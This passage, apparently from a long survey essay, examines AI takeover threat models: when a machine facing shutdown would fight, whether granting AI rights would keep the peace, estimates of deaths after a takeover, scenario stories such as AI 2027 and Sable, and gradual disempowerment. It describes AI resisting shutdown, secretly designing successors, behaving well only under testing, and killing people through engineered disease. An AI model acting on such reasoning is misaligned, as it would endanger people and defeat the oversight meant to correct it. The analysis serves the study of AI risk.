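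Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − *C* − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The first term is the value of running freely from the next step on, and the last is the value of staying under human control. The table uses γ = 0.99, which makes the first term 99. Saklakov assumes that takeovers always succeed, but in the last column they can fail. Failure leaves the machine with nothing, and an attempt carries no other penalty.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of staying under human control | It fights if a certain takeover costs less than | It fights if a free attempt has odds above |
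|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | It never fights | It never fights |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Suppose the machine would lose 20 units of value by carrying out a takeover. If the risk of shutdown is 0.1% at each step, the machine leaves people alone. Then an accident involving some other AI frightens people, and the risk rises to 1%. The machine now gains about 29 units by fighting, although its goals haven't changed. Fighting becomes the better choice for the machine once the risk passes about 0.27% at each step. If people notice that the machine has become more dangerous, they have more reason to switch it off, which makes it more dangerous still.

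Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the machine and shutting it down first. If Δ is negative, trust can last, because fighting would leave the machine worse off and people would give up its help if they shut it down. If Δ is zero or positive, people who understand the machine's position can't safely trust it, so they will try to shut it down first, and the machine will expect them to.

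Even when Δ is negative, people who wrongly suspect a machine of wanting to fight could still attack it. Saklakov therefore argues that a machine's peaceful motives must be evident as well as real, and warns that checking them in a complex system may be computationally infeasible.

In Saklakov's model, a machine that faces no risk of shutdown never fights, so a believable promise not to switch it off would be enough to keep it from fighting. The model assumes that the machine gains as much at each step under human control as it would on its own. Salib and Goldstein reach a different conclusion because they assume that a machine under human control has to spend nearly all its time and computing power on other people's goals, so it could still gain by rebelling even if it were sure to survive.

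Whether a machine fights also depends on how much it values the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, it wouldn't fight even if takeover involved no losses and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. The model is also no reason to stop switching off today's systems, because they couldn't take over. The danger arises when a machine has both long-term goals and a realistic chance of winning.

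### Stronger machines and the cost of rights

The case for a deal weakens as machines become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference if a machine had no use for human work and could defeat humanity quickly and with little loss, before people could destroy anything it valued. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think a machine would have to be extremely powerful to meet these conditions.

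One proposal is to keep war very damaging to both sides. For example, people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if machines attacked. Machines would probably suffer more from this than people would. But the system might go off by accident, and a machine planning an attack would try to disable it first.

The larger difficulty is that Goldstein's war paper considers machines with roughly human power, and superintelligence is by definition well beyond that. His arguments apply mainly to the period before superintelligence arrives. People and machines could build up trade and shared institutions if that period lasts decades, but if it lasts months, either side may have little to lose by abandoning them.

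Rights could also make people lose control sooner. A machine with money could buy weapons, political influence, or chips to make itself smarter. People might have had some chance of defeating it earlier, but none by the time it attacked.

Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their game, denying rights leads to a fight almost at once, so granting them would at worst delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights. Machines could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Machines that broke the rules could lose money or their right to trade, which would only deter machines that had something to lose.

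The claim that rights would at worst delay a fight depends on the game being an accurate model. If developers could keep control through ordinary security and better training, a fight would not be almost certain, and granting rights would needlessly give up an advantage. Goldstein also expects the ban on self-improvement to be among the terms machines would resist most.

Salib and Goldstein try to reassure readers who fear that AI rights would be irreversible by arguing that people would probably override them after a frightening attack by AI. But a machine could draw the same conclusion. If it might lose everything because of another system's crime, its rights are worth less to it, and it has less reason to keep the peace.

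Assadi adds that giving machines rights would strengthen companies' incentive to solve alignment, since a machine that owned its wages would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to. That is plausible, but AI companies would also have less reason to build machines they couldn't own. They would probably lobby hard against a law granting those rights.

### Could machines keep promises better than states?

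People might be able to look inside a machine to see whether it means to keep an agreement, which they can't do with a foreign government. Two AI systems might show each other their source code, or jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement between them. If machines could prove their intentions in these ways, the commitment problem might be less severe for them than for states.

Assadi doubts that this would eliminate the problem. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting one doesn't reveal what it will do. One party could hide a back door in a treaty bot, and a less capable party, as people would be when negotiating with superhuman machines, might not know how to find it.

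Still, people can investigate a machine in ways they can't investigate a rival state. Filan points out that developers can record the data a system learns from and examine all its artificial neurons. They can also run copies of it through thousands of tests. This makes Goldstein's measurement problem look more manageable, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system suspects it is being tested, as recent models often do.

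Machines have no comparable way to inspect people. A machine could reveal everything about itself and still not know whether the next government would honour its contracts. Courts and constitutions are the closest thing people have to readable source code, and machines would know that people can change both.

More reliable promises might not protect people. Assadi's argument depends on machines not being able to trust each other completely, so that each fears its property will be taken next. If machines could make binding promises, they could agree to take everything people own and guarantee never to do the same to another machine.

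## Would machines that took power kill people?

Machines that had taken everything people owned might still let them live. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts mostly fear catastrophe from people using very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it. But most human coups kill only a tiny share of the population, and a machine that had taken control might have no reason to kill anyone.

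Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the deaths in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes a takeover by misaligned AI, and leaves out cases where the machines got power through deals with people that they mostly kept. He sees three main reasons why people might die:

- Killing helps the machines take power or hold on to it. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people.
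- Industry expands until people can't survive. Factories might overheat the planet or take the land that feeds people, and the machines might not care enough to prevent it.
- The machines want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the machines.

Industrial expansion is the only one of these that could kill people without violence.

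### Two stories in which everyone dies

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), has two endings. In the darker one, the United States refuses to slow AI development, and its leading AI secretly designs a successor that serves the machines' own aims. The American and Chinese systems later propose replacing themselves with a joint system that supposedly serves both countries but actually serves the machines. By late 2029, robots do most of the work, most people live on a luxurious basic income, and the machines hold all the real power, which they gained without a war.

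After the AI takes power, factories and solar panels spread for about three months around the places where people live. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are too much in the way. It kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors, while robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. The AI kills people deliberately to clear land for industrial expansion, rather than as a by-product of that expansion.

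In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that such an attack is far from certain to work, because people would also have extraordinary new technology and could use it to defend themselves. Kokotajlo replied that in this ending people never work out how to make AI loyal to them. Buterin's objection is therefore stronger for an earlier stage, when people still control some advanced AI, than for 2030, when the machines would also run the defences.

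The order of events in the scenario matters more than the dates. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that 2027 was the scenario team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median estimate, and that events depend more on how quickly AI improves than on when it arrives.

In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it. Sable still needs people to run power stations and computers, so it tries to weaken humanity without wiping it out. It arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. Doctors need its help to design the treatments, so it can choose whom to save. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots start to replace the missing workers.

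That is already an apocalypse, and it happens before Sable becomes superintelligent. Once it does, it no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would then probably kill the remaining people deliberately, but they also describe how people could die as a side effect. Sable boils the oceans to cool its reactors, and its solar collectors destroy crops and eventually block the sunlight.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that its authors chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. On the same website, they describe the ending as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible; the rest of the story is illustration. They compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which anyone can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

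The comparison with chess supports the prediction that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, but it can't show how the winner would treat them, because a chess game ends at checkmate. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book's argument urgent but not well developed, and the step from winning to killing people does need a separate argument.

### Why an indifferent machine might kill everyone

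In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason why a machine that places no value on people or other living things would kill people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Plants and animals contain energy, and a machine could burn them to start its other projects sooner. Space contains far more energy, but Soares argues that the machine could use both sources. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth even if the machine never touched the planet.

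People who have built one superintelligence might build another that could become a serious rival to the first, and Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever. He doesn't expect trade to save them either, because a machine that could rearrange matter well enough could use the matter in people to make better trading partners. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and he points out that many of those left survive because some people enjoy having them around.

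His argument about rivals is the weakest of these if the machine has complete control. One commenter pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, which would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. A machine with incomplete control would have more reason to worry about rivals. The other arguments are hard to fault if the machine is indifferent to people, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that it would be.

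### How cheap it would be to spare people

In a reply below the essay, Christiano put the probability that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%. He thought Soares should have asked how much a machine would gain by killing them. He guessed that the gain would be between a trillionth and a billionth of the machine's resources.

Most of what machines would lose by sparing people comes from delay. Building as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable would slow the machines down, probably by about a month. Distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach, so any delay loses some resources for good. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, so the loss would be tiny.

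Christiano thinks minds tend to have messy preferences, and that a machine could easily end up caring a tiny amount about the civilisation that made it. If sparing people takes almost no resources, that could be enough for the machine to do it. Human societies spend far more than a trillionth of the world economy, which is about 100 dollars a year, on preserving nature, avoiding harm to strangers, and honouring gods that many of their members don't believe in.

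Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a machine would not spare the Earth just because doing so took little energy. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the machine's energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that if you ask.

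The analogy works against people who think the size of the solar system makes us safe, but it is weaker against Christiano. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he presumably wouldn't kill a stranger to save $77, and sparing humanity is more like not killing the stranger than like giving him money. An indifferent machine would treat the two cases the same. Both sides therefore agree that a completely indifferent machine would probably kill everyone, but disagree about how likely complete indifference is.

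Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Greenblatt expects slight concern to be common, perhaps as a result of training. He also thinks a machine might spare people in order to trade with others who care about them. These could include aliens it might meet, or agents it can never communicate with, if each cooperates by predicting the other's choices ("acausal" trade). Soares accepts that a machine might store human minds and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think people should count on it.

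In the recent hacking tests, several models held back mainly because an attack would harm outsiders. This is some evidence that it would not be unusual for training to give a machine slight concern for people. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a machine that reflected on its goals and changed itself might not keep that concern.

### Concern of the wrong kind

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. Its preferences would interact, so a machine that liked humans might still want to edit them, just as people who love nature might remove its parasites if they could. It might scan everyone's brain and keep only the copies. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that all living things count nearly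 equally and make a paradise for worms.

These examples show how easily slight concern could lead to a horrible future. They are less convincing as an argument that everybody would die, because people survive in several of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call them illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. The darker ending of *AI 2027* is a good example of concern that doesn't help. The AI kills humanity, then keeps engineered creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. These creatures are related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves.

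Greenblatt also accepts that the way to keep people alive with the fewest resources might be unpleasant. Preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the machines' resources, but keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take even less. Keeping them only as computer copies might take about a trillionth. He counts the copies as survivors only if the people agreed to be kept this way, or would accept it on reflection.

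### When slight concern would not be enough

Only a patient machine would lose little by waiting a month. If a machine valued each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200, which is nearly a million times as large as one part in a billion. A slight concern for people would then be far too weak to protect them. Greenblatt adds that impatient machines would also be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to accept a deal.

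Competition among machines could also put any machine that spares people at a disadvantage. Suppose two AI systems are racing to build factories, and one slows down for a few days to protect the climate. The delay loses very little overall, but the slower system may lose nearly everything to the faster one. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An agreement between the machines could prevent it, so in this case people would benefit from the machines' ability to keep promises to each other. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the danger to people would depend more on that system's goals than on competition.

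Slight concern for people would hardly stop machines from killing for advantage. If killing most people raised a machine's chance of keeping power by one percentage point, the gain would be ten million times larger than a billionth, and only strong concern could outweigh it. A machine far more powerful than humanity would gain much less than a percentage point from killing people, so Christiano and Greenblatt expect weaker machines to kill more people while taking over. Weaker machines might need to threaten governments into backing down, or might not be secure while billions of potential enemies were alive. They might also spare people to keep human allies.

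Finally, a machine might care slightly about people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when this would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is unlikely in machines that are managing a huge industrial expansion anyway.

### Greenblatt's numbers

All of Greenblatt's estimates assume that machines have already taken over. He sees about an 85% chance that they would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, and about a 20% chance that slight concern would fail to protect people from industrial expansion. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a roughly 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of much stronger concern, and for machines that don't want to expand quickly, to reach the figures in the first row.

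| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Taking or keeping power | 5%, if expansion hasn't killed everyone | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

If the three risks are independent, humanity escapes all of them with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. He guesses that about 35% of people would die if humanity survived. The expected share of people killed is therefore

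0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity, some four billion people. Using the unrounded 22% hardly changes the result.

An average death toll of half of humanity is compatible with many different outcomes, but it sets a minimum on the chance of an apocalypse, meaning a takeover that kills more than a tenth of humanity. That chance would be lowest if every apocalyptic takeover killed everyone and every other takeover killed exactly a tenth, and even then it would be about 44%. On Greenblatt's figures, a takeover would therefore have close to an even chance of being apocalyptic, and probably a higher one.

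These estimates are judgments, since nobody has data on AI takeovers, and Greenblatt himself calls the notes "pretty low-effort". Doubling each of the three extinction risks would bring the total to about 42%, and halving each would bring it to about 12%. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of slight concern at only 10 to 15%, with most of that chance coming from possible trade with aliens. On that estimate, slight concern would exist and be enough to prevent extinction only about 10% of the time, so extinction would be likely.

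Greenblatt first wrote the notes to argue that deaths would be much higher than someone else expected, but they now serve mainly as an argument against near-certain extinction. He doubts that the difference between his estimate and near-certain extinction should change what anyone does, and Christiano likewise considers a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. The difference still matters for understanding what a takeover would involve, because on these estimates it is not the same thing as an apocalypse.

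### Few deaths or nearly all

John Clark Levin agrees that the subject is highly speculative, but he thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He expects people to fight back desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They would either win early, or the machine would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.

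He also draws a comparison with air crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everybody on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of ability and intention would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity.

Unlike a crashing aircraft, however, a machine could control how much damage it does, and it could choose to stop killing once it judged itself safe. In the Sable story, the machine stops well short of killing everyone for years because it needs workers. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, though it depends on people noticing the danger in time and still being able to organise. In *AI 2027*, people can't organise because the machines have already captured the governments and the media.

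Levin also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, because current models often defy people while hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern only partly, since most of the agents were stubbornly trying to finish an exercise. But they support his broader point that machines can reason badly while acting very capably.

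His numbers look similar to Greenblatt's at first sight:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

But these probabilities cover every outcome Levin considers, including those where superintelligence is aligned or constrained well enough to do little harm. His 29% is therefore not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover.

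Levin says that his expected death toll is about 89% if there is a takeover. This figure follows if takeovers are the 37% of outcomes in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle row. Expected deaths are then 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points, and 33/37 is 89%. On these assumptions, 78% of takeovers would lead to extinction or near-extinction, about three times Greenblatt's figure.

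This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 13 of the 63 percentage points in the last row were such takeovers, the expected death toll after a takeover would fall to 33/50, or 66%. So the 89% depends partly on what counts as a takeover, and most of the "few die" half of Levin's view describes worlds where machines never take power.

### Could machines physically kill everyone?

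A machine that tried to kill everyone might fail to reach them all. In 2025 a team at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team set aside whether AI would try. It began with the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

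The hypothesis held up best for nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Levin notes that within decades of Hiroshima people could destroy city centres many thousands of times over, but RAND's result shows that this is still very different from being able to kill everyone.

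Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but that AI would also have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI got enough of them produced without anyone stopping it.

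The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a RAND study found AI currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause considerable devastation. This finding is reassuring only about extinction. A nuclear war that left some survivors, or a pandemic far milder than the ones RAND considered, could easily kill a tenth of humanity.

Vermeer's team also found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. These requirements would be serious obstacles for an AI that starts without power. After a complete takeover, the machines would already control the physical systems and would have much less need for secrecy or human help. They might still depend on people for maintenance,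 as Sable does at first, but robots could end that dependence.

The main missing requirement for extinction would then be the goal of causing it. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for deliberate attacks. But if machines that had taken over were indifferent to people, they could expand their industry for decades and make the Earth uninhabitable without aiming to kill anyone.

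## Could a transition without violence still be a catastrophe?

Machines might also come to run the world without violence and without seizing power. A company could let AI do its accounts because it makes fewer mistakes than people, and later let it choose suppliers and decide whom to hire. A minister could start by asking an AI system to check a budget and end up signing whatever it drafts. Courts could let AI systems own property, and some of them would grow rich. After a few decades, machines would make nearly every important decision.

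*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. The early stages of the transition might therefore not look like a contest between people and machines.

### Four routes to one outcome

The software developer Charles Simon, in *Will computers revolt?* (2019), asks whether a conflict between people and computers would be violent. His article, in the journal Technological Forecasting & Social Change, sets out four scenarios:

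- **Peaceful coexistence.** Computers give good advice, so people follow more and more of it. A president is unlikely to unplug the adviser that helped him get elected.
- **Mad man.** A despot or a company uses early AGI to gain power, more likely by swaying opinion and markets than by armed force. Simon expects this danger to pass within a few generations of machines, because later ones would refuse destructive orders.
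- **Mad machine.** One machine turns destructive. The others hunt down its backups, since it threatens them too.
- **Mad mankind.** People revolt, and those who profit from the machines defend them with the government's help, as British factory owners did against the Luddites in 1812.

In all four, the machines end up as the dominant intelligence, build their own civilisation and need nothing from people. Humans live comfortably, probably in much smaller numbers. The machines look after them roughly as people look after pets, and remove the few humans who are destructive. Simon thinks people can choose how this outcome comes about but can't avoid it.

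Some of his reasons for calm look weaker now. He expected a drive for self-preservation only in machines explicitly programmed to have one, which the blackmail tests made doubtful. His more lasting point is that the amount of violence during the transition is a poor guide to its outcome. If living as pets would be bad for humans, it would still be bad after a peaceful transition.

### Reasons to welcome it

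Matthew Barnett, who argued that legal rights could keep machines from attacking people, also thinks it may be right to let machines gain power. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which humanity loses most of its relative wealth, prestige and influence but continues to live alongside the machines. He doesn't consider disempowerment peaceful if machines steal humanity's wealth, take away all human rights or heat the atmosphere until everyone dies.

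Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost power as a class, but many grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. He also compares AI to a child. Parents accept that a child will grow up and may become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat a machine with a similarly sophisticated mind differently just because it isn't biological. He would still extend freedoms gradually, since people know much less about how machines will behave.

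One reader objected that the rising classes overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, whereas AI systems are so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. The reader added that humans would start out with all the wealth. Barnett replied that AI labour might earn more than that cost at first, and that a system built to serve a billionaire might become independent when the billionaire died. Another reader pointed out that a machine's preferences depend on its training, so a company could ask its model to sign its new rights back to the company. The rights would then give more power to AI companies rather than to the machines.

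Another problem is that Barnett's definition of a peaceful transition already includes part of the good outcome. He wouldn't call a transition peaceful if machines left people destitute by theft. It is harder to say whether a transition that is merely lawful and free of force would leave people well off.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is more enthusiastic. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable:

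1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton regards this transition as a great stage in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but the new beings will be able to design one another. He thinks people can choose to see them as offspring and be proud of them.

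Patel accepted all four premises but did not find them reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over the world, and that its present state is "pretty bad". He also wants any change to be voluntary.

That last wish is hard to reconcile with his argument. If nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either, and succession could go ahead against most people's wishes. The fourth premise is also less certain than he suggests because, as Zador and LeCun noted, the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

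The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the worry about AI is really about descendants. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he argues that values change faster when human capacities grow faster. As growth speeds up, older people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. The argument is much the same whether the newcomers are machines or humans. Hanson admits that holding back progress until people can control their descendants' values deserves consideration, but he compares those who would do so to political totalitarians.

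Readers who discussed the comment doubted that AI is much like a descendant. One said that calling a nuclear weapon humanity's child would be no reason to treat it as a child. Another said that generations have disagreed about gods and enemies, but the young have not usually had both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders.

Hanson's point counts against treating any loss of influence as a catastrophe, since every generation eventually loses its influence. But machines could do well in a world where no human could live. Human children need the same air, food and farmland as their parents, so a world that suits the children usually keeps the parents alive too.

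### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP.

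States that live on oil revenue show what can happen when a government depends less on its citizens. They need less tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines staffed the police, every government could be in a similar position. This could happen even if the machines never sought power, because companies and states would adopt AI to avoid being overtaken by competitors that did.

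Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

Remedies for one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. That makes up for lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Culture could also become more dangerous. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* emphasises that this limit would no longer apply once human labour was obsolete.

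Owning the machines might not be enough to protect people. In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin suggested that if all the profit flows back to humans, they will be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud agreed that setting up such protections would be a great idea. But states have seized property before, and shares in an AI company are worth something only while somebody enforces the shareholders' rights. Most people also own few shares.

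In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, that society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make things worse but none that would slow the process, such as a mass movement against AI. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. If he is right, the gradual path is less likely to end in catastrophe, but also less likely to be peaceful.

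The two sides may be describing different stages of the transition. Simon points out that most uprisings happen in hard times, and that comfortable people rarely want to go back to how things were. While AI was making people richer, they could resist but would have little reason to. By the time they had a reason, machines might be doing the policing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become good at predicting and suppressing unrest.

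*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over important decisions and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to machines is not a catastrophe in itself. A country that lets AI run its railways, but could still take back control, does not meet this test.

### A peaceful deal that leaves people worse off

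In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a relationship in which humans and machines need each other could fail without any fighting. Some people hope that this mutual need will keep the two on good terms. Mohseni separates what people had before AI from what they would be left with if bargaining with AI failed. A deal only has to be better than the second, so it could still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

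Imagine a shopkeeper who earns 100 dollars a day. A supermarket opens nearby and could take enough of his customers to reduce that to 50. It offers him a job paying 60, and he accepts. Both sides prefer this to competing, and neither wastes money on a price war, but the shopkeeper was better off before the supermarket came.

In Mohseni's model, people have all the world's resources before AI, and then divide them with an AI. AI lets people get more from the same resources, so in one of his examples they need only a third of what they had to live as well as before. If bargaining failed, their welfare would fall to half its level before AI. This could happen without a war, because the AI might outbid people for land, energy and materials.

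An AI that doesn't care about people will give up resources only if they have some leverage over it. One source of leverage is dependence: the AI produces less without human workers and institutions. The other is the damage people could do to it if bargaining failed. A deal that leaves people better off than before is possible only if

(1 − θ) + γ > *x*

Here θ is the fraction of the AI's full output that it could produce without people, γ is the fraction that people could destroy, and *x* is the share of resources people need to live as well as before, in this case a third.

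The table applies the model to an AI that people can't damage (γ = 0). In the last column, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster.

| Output the AI could produce alone | Most it could give up and still gain | Result with equal bargaining power | Result if the AI has nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% of resources | People get 39%, welfare about 110 | People get 13%, welfare about 50 |
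| 60% | 40% | People get 25%, welfare 84 | People get 13%, welfare about 50 |
| 80% | 20% | People get 16%, welfare 61 | People get 13%, welfare about 50 |
| 100% | Nothing | No deal, welfare 50 | No deal, welfare 50 |

In the first row, the AI depends on people for most of its output, and with equal bargaining power people end up slightly better off than before. But an AI with strong bargaining power would offer them just enough to make refusal unattractive, and they would accept and live half as well as before AI. The deal would be peaceful and, in the economist's sense, efficient, because no other division could make one side better off without making the other worse off.

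In the second row, a deal that benefited everyone would be possible, since people need 33% and the AI could give up 40% without being worse off. But even equal bargaining power gets people only 25%.

Making the AI a thousand times more productive would not change the table, because its output alone would grow in proportion to its output with human help. Productivity matters more for the value of threats. Suppose the AI needs no human help, but people could destroy 40 units of its output. If it can produce 100 units, the threat could be worth up to 40% of resources, which is more than people need. If it can produce 1,000, the same threat is worth at most 4%.

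Once the AI no longer needs or fears people, they will stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Suppose it gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. With the numbers above and an AI that holds all the bargaining power, the weight on human welfare must be about 90% if the AI gets 10 units of output from all the world's resources, and 99% if it gets 100. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units of measurement, so only the upward trend is meaningful.

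Mohseni's argument is compatible with Christiano's view that a tiny amount of concern might be enough to keep people alive, because Mohseni asks what it would take to keep them as well off as before. A machine with slight concern for people might keep everyone alive on far less than they have now.

That concern might also not last. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Suppose caring systems leave a third of their resources to people, and monitors take half the resources of any selfish system they catch. If they catch half of the selfish systems, the expected penalty is 25%, which is less than the third that a selfish system gains by not sharing, so selfish systems spread. If they catch 80%, the expected penalty is 40%, and selfish systems die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, this works only while fewer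 than a sixth of them are selfish. Above that, there are too few honest monitors to catch enough selfish systems.

### What Mohseni assumes

The model shows what follows from its premises, but it can't show that they are true. Mohseni lists them openly. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will:

- need people less
- lose a smaller part of its output if bargaining fails
- bargain more effectively
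- leave people with less if there is no deal.

His claim that alignment would need to be nearly perfect also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, and the result about selfish systems assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources.

The first premise is plausible for machines that can do all human work and run the whole supply chain for chips. But some economists expect new tasks for people to keep appearing, in which case the machines might never stop depending on people. The last item in the list is the most doubtful. If the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed. Mohseni agrees that people would then be no worse off than before, although the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

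The welfare of 50 in the table is therefore an assumption, and the results in the right-hand column follow directly from it. The model is most useful for correcting the idea that people are safe as long as machines gain something from cooperating with them.

It also treats humanity mostly as one party, which is an optimistic assumption. If many groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the chips and other inputs the AI depends on. They stay better off than before until the AI could produce about 92% of its output without those inputs, but everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Average human welfare could rise while most people become poorer.

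Law could protect people. It could give machines rights that make trade more attractive than war or, as Hanson has suggested, let people live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is an AI, its concern for people matters as much as it would without the law.

### When people can't afford food

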